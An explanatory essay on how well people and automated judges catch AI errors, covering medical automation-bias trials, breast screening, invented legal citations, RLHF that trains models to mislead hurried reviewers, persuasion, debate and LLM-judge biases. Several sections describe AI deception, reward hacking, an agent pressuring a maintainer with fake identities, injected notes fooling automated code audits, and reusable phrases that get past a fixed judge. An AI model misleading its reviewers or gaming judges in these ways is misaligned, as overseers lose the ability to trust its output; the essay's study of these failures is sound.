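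Training doctors in how AI fails doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 points lower out of 100 than the others, after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 28 points on average.

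The training may have reduced the damage, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better alone.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, a gap that making doctors more suspicious of AI would not have narrowed.

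### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial provides the best evidence for combining AI with human readers. It randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

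AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These cover interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This shows that AI-supported screening wasn't appreciably worse, but the 12% reduction could be due to chance. The rate of false alarms was the same in both groups.

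The trial also reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Each percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers (with AI, 6.4 ÷ 7.95), so it would rise even if the additional cancers were harmless. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, with only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives later. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says that most were small invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

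MASAI is consistent with the experiments in which reviewers were given wrong advice. Its radiologists may sometimes have accepted the AI's mistakes, but the AI's correct marks and scores more than made up for this. The AI also determined which mammograms got a second human reader, so the radiologists could concentrate on the riskiest ones.

### Invented citations

A reviewer can check a legal citation much more easily than a mammogram. Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington School of Law, says in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that lawyers must read the cases they cite, even if AI suggested them.

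Yet fake cases keep reaching the courts. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that citations follow a fixed format, which AI can easily imitate. No lawyer knows every past case, so a fake looks just like a real case the lawyer hasn't come across. Specialised legal research tools also hallucinate, at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

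Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions about filings with AI-invented material. It listed 1,870 cases on 11 August 2026 (Sugar, 2026, *A Spoonful Of Sugar*) and 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill, 2026), an increase of about five cases a day.

Professionals aren't responsible for all the AI errors in court filings. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict, which found that 60% of the US cases with such errors involved people representing themselves. Of the 3,609 errors it examined, 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A lawyer who only checks that each case exists would miss nearly half of the errors.

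Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes one lawyer's filings in a New York trademark dispute, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. In June 2025, he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the case against his client. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited didn't exist. The judge ordered him to explain, and his response, which also appeared to be AI-generated, contained another false citation. She warned him that using new technology didn't excuse him from checking. While that matter was still open, he filed another brief that cited an invented case.

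Under oath in August 2025, the lawyer said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026, the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October, she made the lawyer personally liable for $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

Checking a few citations would probably have exposed the problem. If he had looked up five of the 60 at random, he would have had a 75% chance of finding at least one fake. With ten, the chance would have been about 95%.

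A law clerk noticed invented quotations in a Louisiana lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, then signed and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

The penalties vary widely. The Louisiana lawyer had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course. A Connecticut lawyer was fined $3,500 and referred to the state bar, which can discipline lawyers, and an Oregon lawyer had to pay $109,700. But Legal Reader puts the total of all recorded monetary sanctions at just over $1.15 million, or roughly $1,000 for each US case in the database at about that time. A fine also can't deter someone who believes the citations are real, as the Louisiana lawyer did.

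Charlotin says the *AI Hallucination Cases* database doesn't track all fake citations or all AI use in court filings, so there's no way to calculate from it how often lawyers fail to check AI output. Its 1,492 US cases would represent about 0.15% of AI-assisted filings if there were a million such filings, and about 3% if there were 50,000. Neither figure includes fake citations that nobody noticed. Some of the growth in cases may also come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

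### Officials with risk scores

Officials who use software to make decisions about people have a harder time checking its output than lawyers do, because they can't look up the answer. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, but the judge can't check that prediction when making the decision.

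In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how people use such scores by asking online workers to predict defendants' behaviour, with or without the software's estimate. Even the participants who saw the estimate predicted less accurately than the software alone. They also couldn't reliably judge how accurate the software or their own predictions were. Seeing the estimate led them to raise their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this effect.

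Gaube and colleagues cite Green and Chen's work as evidence that human oversight can introduce errors and biases. Green and Chen's participants did not achieve synergy, the most demanding standard in Gaube and colleagues' framework, which requires a person and an AI system together to do better than either would alone.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, reports an experiment with a judge instead of online workers. The experiment, in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly varied whether the judge received the software's recommendation. The recommendations didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, so the judge and software together also fell short of synergy. But software alone would have done worse than the judge, the reverse of what Green and Chen found. That comparison is less direct, because nobody could observe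 how defendants would have behaved under decisions the court didn't make.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The requirement then does harm by making a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision. Green would instead require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

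Some officials do recognise wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information of their own, including what the caller had told them. An official who sees only the data the software used is much less able to spot errors.

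This undermines Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it supports his demand for evidence. An agency could test its staff with wrong scores before relying on them to review real ones. If the staff spot the errors no better than chance, keeping them as a safeguard would mislead the public in the way Green describes.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training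 and authority.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, except in some policing and border uses. One person is enough for other high-risk systems.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

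Awareness is probably the weakest of these requirements. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an organisation could comply with much of it on paper without finding out whether its overseers catch any errors.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

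One remedy is to have the professional record a judgement before the AI's answer appears. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that this reduces over-reliance. The professional can still change that judgement afterwards, but has to notice the disagreement first. A pre-filled answer, like those Deep Funding gave its jurors, increases over-reliance because agreeing takes no work.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested this practice on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who committed first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Agreeing less often could prevent harm when the AI is worse than the professional, but it would add to the problem where doctors already underuse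 a better model, as in the 2024 trial.

Breast screening offers one way to avoid this problem. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the mammogram went to a group discussion even if both radiologists had considered it normal. The AI's result could therefore add a suspicion without leading the radiologists to dismiss their own. This worked better than two radiologists alone. However, the hospital still paid for two human readings of every mammogram and didn't get the time savings seen in MASAI.

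Reviewers in any profession need extra time to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to assess a case unaided and two to review the AI's assessment. Doing both takes twelve minutes per case instead of two. If doctors judged first in only a random tenth of cases, the average would be three minutes, and the hospital would still learn how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's. A lawyer could do something similar by reading each case before reading the AI's description of it.

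### Reasons, accountability and training

Explanations from the AI do not consistently reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* says that they can increase it, and that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A quoted passage with a page number makes a legal claim easy to check, but a fluent paragraph about why a scan looks normal may make the conclusion more persuasive without making it easier to check.

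Organisations can also require professionals to give reasons for their decisions. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* proposes that doctors explicitly confirm each AI recommendation before it enters the medical record, and that software make it easy to disagree. It offers no measurements of either proposal. If a hospital asks for reasons only when a doctor disagrees, agreeing is quicker, and the annotation experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that many doctors would choose the quicker option. Asking for reasons in both cases would remove the imbalance, but it would take more time, and doctors might have a chatbot write the reasons.

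In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people in a laboratory study made fewer errors from over-relying on automation when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Lawyers already answer for every citation, but many still don't check them. Some courts now require lawyers to disclose when they have used AI, so that judges know which briefs to examine. The legal journalist Joe Patrice expects these disclosures to become useless once nearly every document carries one. According to UNC Law Library, another new court rule requires filings to include a verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers already had a duty to check this, but the rule may remind some of them to do it.

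The strongest measured improvement among trained doctors came from a warning about each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, including three recommendations with deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

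Three more model ratings cost little compared with a doctor's time, but they add a second automated assessment that the doctor may come to trust too much. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. The trial probably understates this danger, because other models may spot errors inserted by researchers more easily than errors ChatGPT makes by itself.

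## Experiments with output made to convince the reviewer

In the trials with ChatGPT, researchers inserted the errors by hand, without designing them to get past a particular doctor. Reviewers may have a harder time with output made to win their approval.

Suppose the archivist reads a caption that dates a photograph of a market to 1908, when the right year is 1921. The captioning system may have misread a shop sign, which is an accidental error. Or its developer may have trained it on thousands of verdicts from archivists who preferred captions with exact years, so it gives exact years even when it has no basis for them, although nobody intended that. Or a dealer who wants to sell prints as older than they are may have told the system to argue for 1908. That is deliberate deception, like the fake identities an AI agent used to pressure a software maintainer.

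The caption is equally wrong in each case, but the archivist's chances of noticing differ. She would spot many accidental errors. Training on approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers spot and leave the ones they miss, and a deceiver can also choose what evidence to show her. If the museum measured her detection rate with accidental errors, it could overestimate how well she will detect errors that come from approval training or deception.

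### How training on approval rewards looking right

Developers commonly train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People first rate a sample of a model's answers or choose the better of two. They are too slow to rate every answer the model writes in training, so the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their ratings. The main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

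The algorithm gets information about whether an answer is right only through the raters' judgments. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, and raters approve 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is 55%. If adding invented quotations to its wrong answers gets 60% of them approved, its overall approval rate rises to 70%. The model is still right only half the time, and the share of approved answers that are wrong has risen from 27% to 43%. Without the quotations, it would have to get 80% of its answers right to reach 70% approval, which on hard questions may be much harder to learn than inventing quotations.

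A model can mislead reviewers without intending to deceive them. AI systems that write Community Notes and learn from volunteers' ratings also have an incentive to convince the people who rate their work.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was nearly 4,000 words long (about 5,000 tokens), which takes most people about fifteen minutes to read.

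In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own tests. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward stood in for the students' approval, since students in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

For each task, people judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbots' answers.

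| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. The reviewers were no less diligent, since the readers used their full three minutes for both versions and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

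The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so students relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed every test a student wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but was easier to recognise as wrong.

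When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often. They also tested a type of automated detector that had identified deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly in earlier work. It did little better than guessing on their RLHF-trained model, so detectors that work against deliberate deception may not catch errors that training has made convincing by accident.

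### A flawed experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. They explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. When they reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

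They then gave both models the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

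The original team's reply appears in a LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting long inputs is common when computing power is limited. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long references. That describes many reviewers fairly, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should also miss most of the passage.

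The setup resembles a captioning system that sees only one corner of each photograph and is graded by someone who never looks at the photograph, so it can learn little except how to sound right. The human results still show how badly hurried reviewers cope with such output, but they provide little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces it. Chandna and his coauthors accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

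*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern in how models write. After RLHF, the share of responses with the evaluator's top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test where the model helps a shopper, RLHF also increased unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague wording and *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements). These results measure the language, so they don't show how many false claims a careful reviewer would accept.

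Developers could reduce the incentive by collecting ratings later. A shopper may be delighted to hear that a television has a certain feature, and much less pleased after unpacking it and finding the feature missing. *RLHS* (2025) therefore trains a model on feedback that accounts for simulated consequences. This model did better than one trained on immediate ratings on a benchmark for hallucination, flattery and privacy. The approach depends on consequences revealing the error, which may never happen with a wrong caption.

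### Out-persuading expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a person. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

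The researchers compared each group's final ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
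| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for about eight more hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, while those who had talked with canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

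The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

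Tailoring messages to individuals may matter less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that one study found AI messages more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile, while a larger study found only small effects.

### Persuasion and a duty to check

These participants were giving opinions on policy, where there may be no right answer, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. A reviewer with time, sources and a duty to check is in a very different position, so a 13-point shift in agreement doesn't mean that a reviewer would approve 13% more false claims. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This decline matters less for a final check, because an approval takes effect before the reviewer has had time to reconsider.

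Participants largely couldn't tell when their partner was saying false things. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up, so a reviewer can't rely on suspicion to decide which claims to look up.

Looking up every claim also takes time. At fifteen minutes each, 37 claims would take more than nine hours, and 12 would take three. A reviewer could refuse to accept more claims than they have time to check, although Hackenburg and colleagues tested how shorter messages affect opinions, not error detection.

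Access to sources may not be enough either. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who researched an AI system's long answers online were more confident in the answers afterwards, even when they were wrong. Someone looking for support for a claim can often find something that seems to fit, so checking works better when it includes looking for evidence against the claim.

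### Debate between models

Another AI system could supply that evidence. In a *debate*, two models defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single model defends one answer, which is wrong half the time. A consultant defending a wrong answer represents a deliberately deceptive AI.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in the experiments of 2023 and 2024, human and model judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant. Human judges with a consultant often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate has a reason to bring up. But in the best-known of these experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed that advantage in tests with model judges, debate didn't consistently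 beat letting the judges answer directly.

In the most recent human study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. One question was whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and was given no hidden text. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

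Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that reading a debate helped people correct themselves, but weaker evidence that debate beats a consultant, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. The percentages imply only about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultant group, so the gap between the groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

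Even after the debate, 42% of the judgments were wrong. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence was a useful signal, but a quarter of the judgments made with at least 85% confidence were still wrong.

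People do better on some subjects. With debate, judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reached 70.1% accuracy on claims about Covid-19. Different questions and starting beliefs could explain the higher figure.

In a debate, a dishonest debater can also exploit the judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed the reasons human judges gave for their verdicts. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but whatever reasoning judges mainly relied on, it did not protect them from arguments aimed at their biases.

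### Arguments on both sides and written critiques

A reviewer can get some of the benefit of debate with less work by reading one argument for each candidate answer. Recchia and colleagues tested this on 192 people who answered questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The participants could question a chatbot that they knew was right most of the time. Half of them first read a chatbot-written argument for each answer.

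People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they used the chatbot, but the chatbot alone was right 75% of the time. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference too small to establish an overall benefit. Those who had read both did better on questions that the chatbot got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. They were also less inclined to move towards the chatbot's answer.

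Each person faced one question on which the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people (38%) answered it correctly. Accuracy was about 82% when the chatbot's initial answer was right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people had made it contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Questioning the chatbot can therefore expose its errors, but most people in this study didn't manage to do so.

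A model can also help by writing a critique that points out possible faults and leaves the verdict to the reviewer. McAleese and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to find bugs in AI-written code. Wen and colleagues objected that most research on such aids hadn't tested them on the subtle, misleading errors that reviewers most need help with.

Critics could also help during training, before any reviewer sees the work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies before a judge model decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, compared with standard training on an AI judge's scores. They also cite a 2026 study in which debaters got better at mathematics but learned to exploit the weaker model judging them.

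### When the helper is wrong

A reviewer who has a helper must also check for the helper's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of the errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those in which it missed something.

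If one in ten of the AI's assessments were wrong, the reviewers would object to about twice as many right assessments as wrong ones. Reviewers also didn't always act on the errors they recognised. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's assessment was wrong, and 17% where it was right.

Showing people alternatives doesn't fully solve this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The model was wrong on 76 of the 122, so the alternatives helped less on most of the questions.

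How much people rely on an assistant also depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied too much on an assistant when they saw its verdict together with its evidence and reasoning, or with its level of confidence, but not when they saw only the verdict or only the evidence. Showing them two contrasting verdicts, each with its reasons, also seemed to reduce overreliance. An assistant that shows only its evidence may therefore be safer, though people can't save time by copying its answer.

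None of these formats helps much if the helper shares the proposer's mistake. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that learned from the same mistaken book as the captioning system would miss the wrong dates in the captions, much as a shared summary misled all the archivists.

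## Human judges compared with automated judges

If an AI that helps the reviewer can repeat the proposer's mistakes, so can an AI that replaces the reviewer. A museum that wants to hand the archivist's job to a second language model therefore needs to know whether the archivist or the model is more often right about the same captions, but most published comparisons measure something easier.

### Agreement is not accuracy

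Researchers usually test an automated judge by counting how often it agrees with people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, compared 54 language-model judges with three expert annotators, who marked each of 1,994 answers. This method lowers a judge's score when the judge is right and the people are wrong.

Suppose the archivist labels 1,000 captions and gets 900 right. One automated judge is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of hers, so it agrees with her on 86% of the captions (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). Another judge makes all 100 of her mistakes and 50 more of its own. It is right 85% of the time but agrees with her on 95% of the captions, so a museum that chose between the judges by their agreement with her would pick the less accurate one.

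In *GITSEARCH*, Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score AI-written Community Notes against human-written notes that X had rated helpful. But when people compared the two directly, they preferred the AI note 69% of the time. An AI note could therefore lose marks for differing from a worse human note, so Singh and colleagues relied mainly on the human comparisons.

The score also depends on who labels the claims. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three automated judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of about a hundred claims, and with another annotator on 80% to 90% of a different hundred. GPT-5.2 flagged twelve claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement, and either the model or the annotator could have been right.

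Items with known answers avoid this problem. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) used pairs of database entries that either did or didn't describe the same thing. Two annotators' combined scores were right for every matching pair but for only 83% of the non-matching pairs. Claude Opus 4.7's scores correlated strongly with theirs (0.92), but a judge could reach that figure partly by wrongly accepting the same non-matching pairs.

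### How a language-model judge works

A language-model judge is usually an ordinary model prompted with the item to be judged, a list of criteria and sometimes a source, a reference answer or a few marked examples. It returns a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two items. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, GPT-5.4 marked each answer from 0 to 2. Its prompt included three marked examples and the passages the chatbot had retrieved.

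Automated judges have several known faults. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists *position bias*, where a judge favours an answer because of its place in the order, and *self-preference*, where it favours its own output. Judges may also reward length (*verbosity bias*) or, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a confident tone in a wrong answer. Position bias is easy to test by swapping the two answers and asking again. Self-preference is harder to establish. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text because the text is better.

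An automated judge may also follow instructions or accept claims in the item it is judging, as with the instructions that authors hid in papers. Developers often try to prevent this through the judge's prompt. One of the prompts in *CompareDR* (2026), for example, tells the judge to treat all content as untrusted, name its evidence, and not rely on facts from memory.

Telling automated judges to check the claims they are given may not be enough to keep false ones from misleading them. *Trusting the Tool* describes 16,572 automated security audits of code, some of which included false notes. A note claiming that a missing safety check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. A note claiming that an existing check was missing did no significant harm, since the models tended to look for the check and find it. Telling models to verify the reassuring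 notes didn't reliably help. Checking each note in a separate step, then showing the judge which ones failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance.

Judges also need a source to check against. In a funding pitch on Manifund, a solo researcher reports testing four models on 200 AI-written texts about technology news, all containing fabricated claims. Without the source, the models approved between 43% and 100% of the texts. With the source and an instruction to reject anything it didn't support, one model approved none and another approved 65.5%. When one judge had to quote support for each line or mark the support as missing, its approval rate fell from 11% to 0.5%. This work isn't peer-reviewed. Because every text contained fabrications, a judge that rejected everything would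 have scored perfectly, so the line-by-line method also needs a test on accurate texts.

### Tests of recent judges

Some of these faults are shrinking. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias had almost disappeared from the five 2026 language-model judges it tested, but all five still had a verbosity bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no verbosity bias in any of 21 judges, but it used one set of instructions and one measure of length, and it warns against assuming that the result holds elsewhere.

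The direction of length bias can also differ between models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the models favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five models chose it at least 88% of the time. Judges that handle images as well as text seem to lag behind text-only judges, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference among them.

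The choice of model can matter much more than the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* reports *Cohen's kappa* scores, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. GPT-4o scored 0.309, GPT-5.4 scored 0.606 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875. If both answers in a comparison are equally likely to be the better one, these scores correspond to agreement on about 65%, 80% and 94% of comparisons.

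Automated judges can be too strict or too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had two of its authors mark answers to legal questions against the official answers. The automated judge rejected 15% of the answers they considered right (10.8 ÷ 72) and accepted 3% of those they considered wrong (0.9 ÷ 28). It often rejected answers that were accurate but not specific enough. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, the judge was more lenient than people, giving an average correctness score of 1.44 out of 2, compared with 1.24 from people. The kappa was only 0.144, so the judge and the people often disagreed about which answers deserved the marks.

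A lenient judge can't make up for its errors by judging more items. Suppose a judge approves 95% of right answers, about 60% of wrong ones, and 88% of a large batch overall. About 80% of the batch is then right. But if the 60% is uncertain by ten points either way, the true share could be from 72% to 84%, however many more answers the judge marks. *The RAT* (2026) reports this problem after adding automated verdicts to 200 human-labelled examples. The judges wrongly accepted so many answers that large numbers of their verdicts couldn't replace even a modest number of human ones.

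### One trick that works on every item

A proposer who finds a phrase that gets one bad caption past a fixed automated judge can reuse that phrase in the next thousand captions. If the judge runs on a publicly available model, the proposer can test phrases privately before submitting anything.

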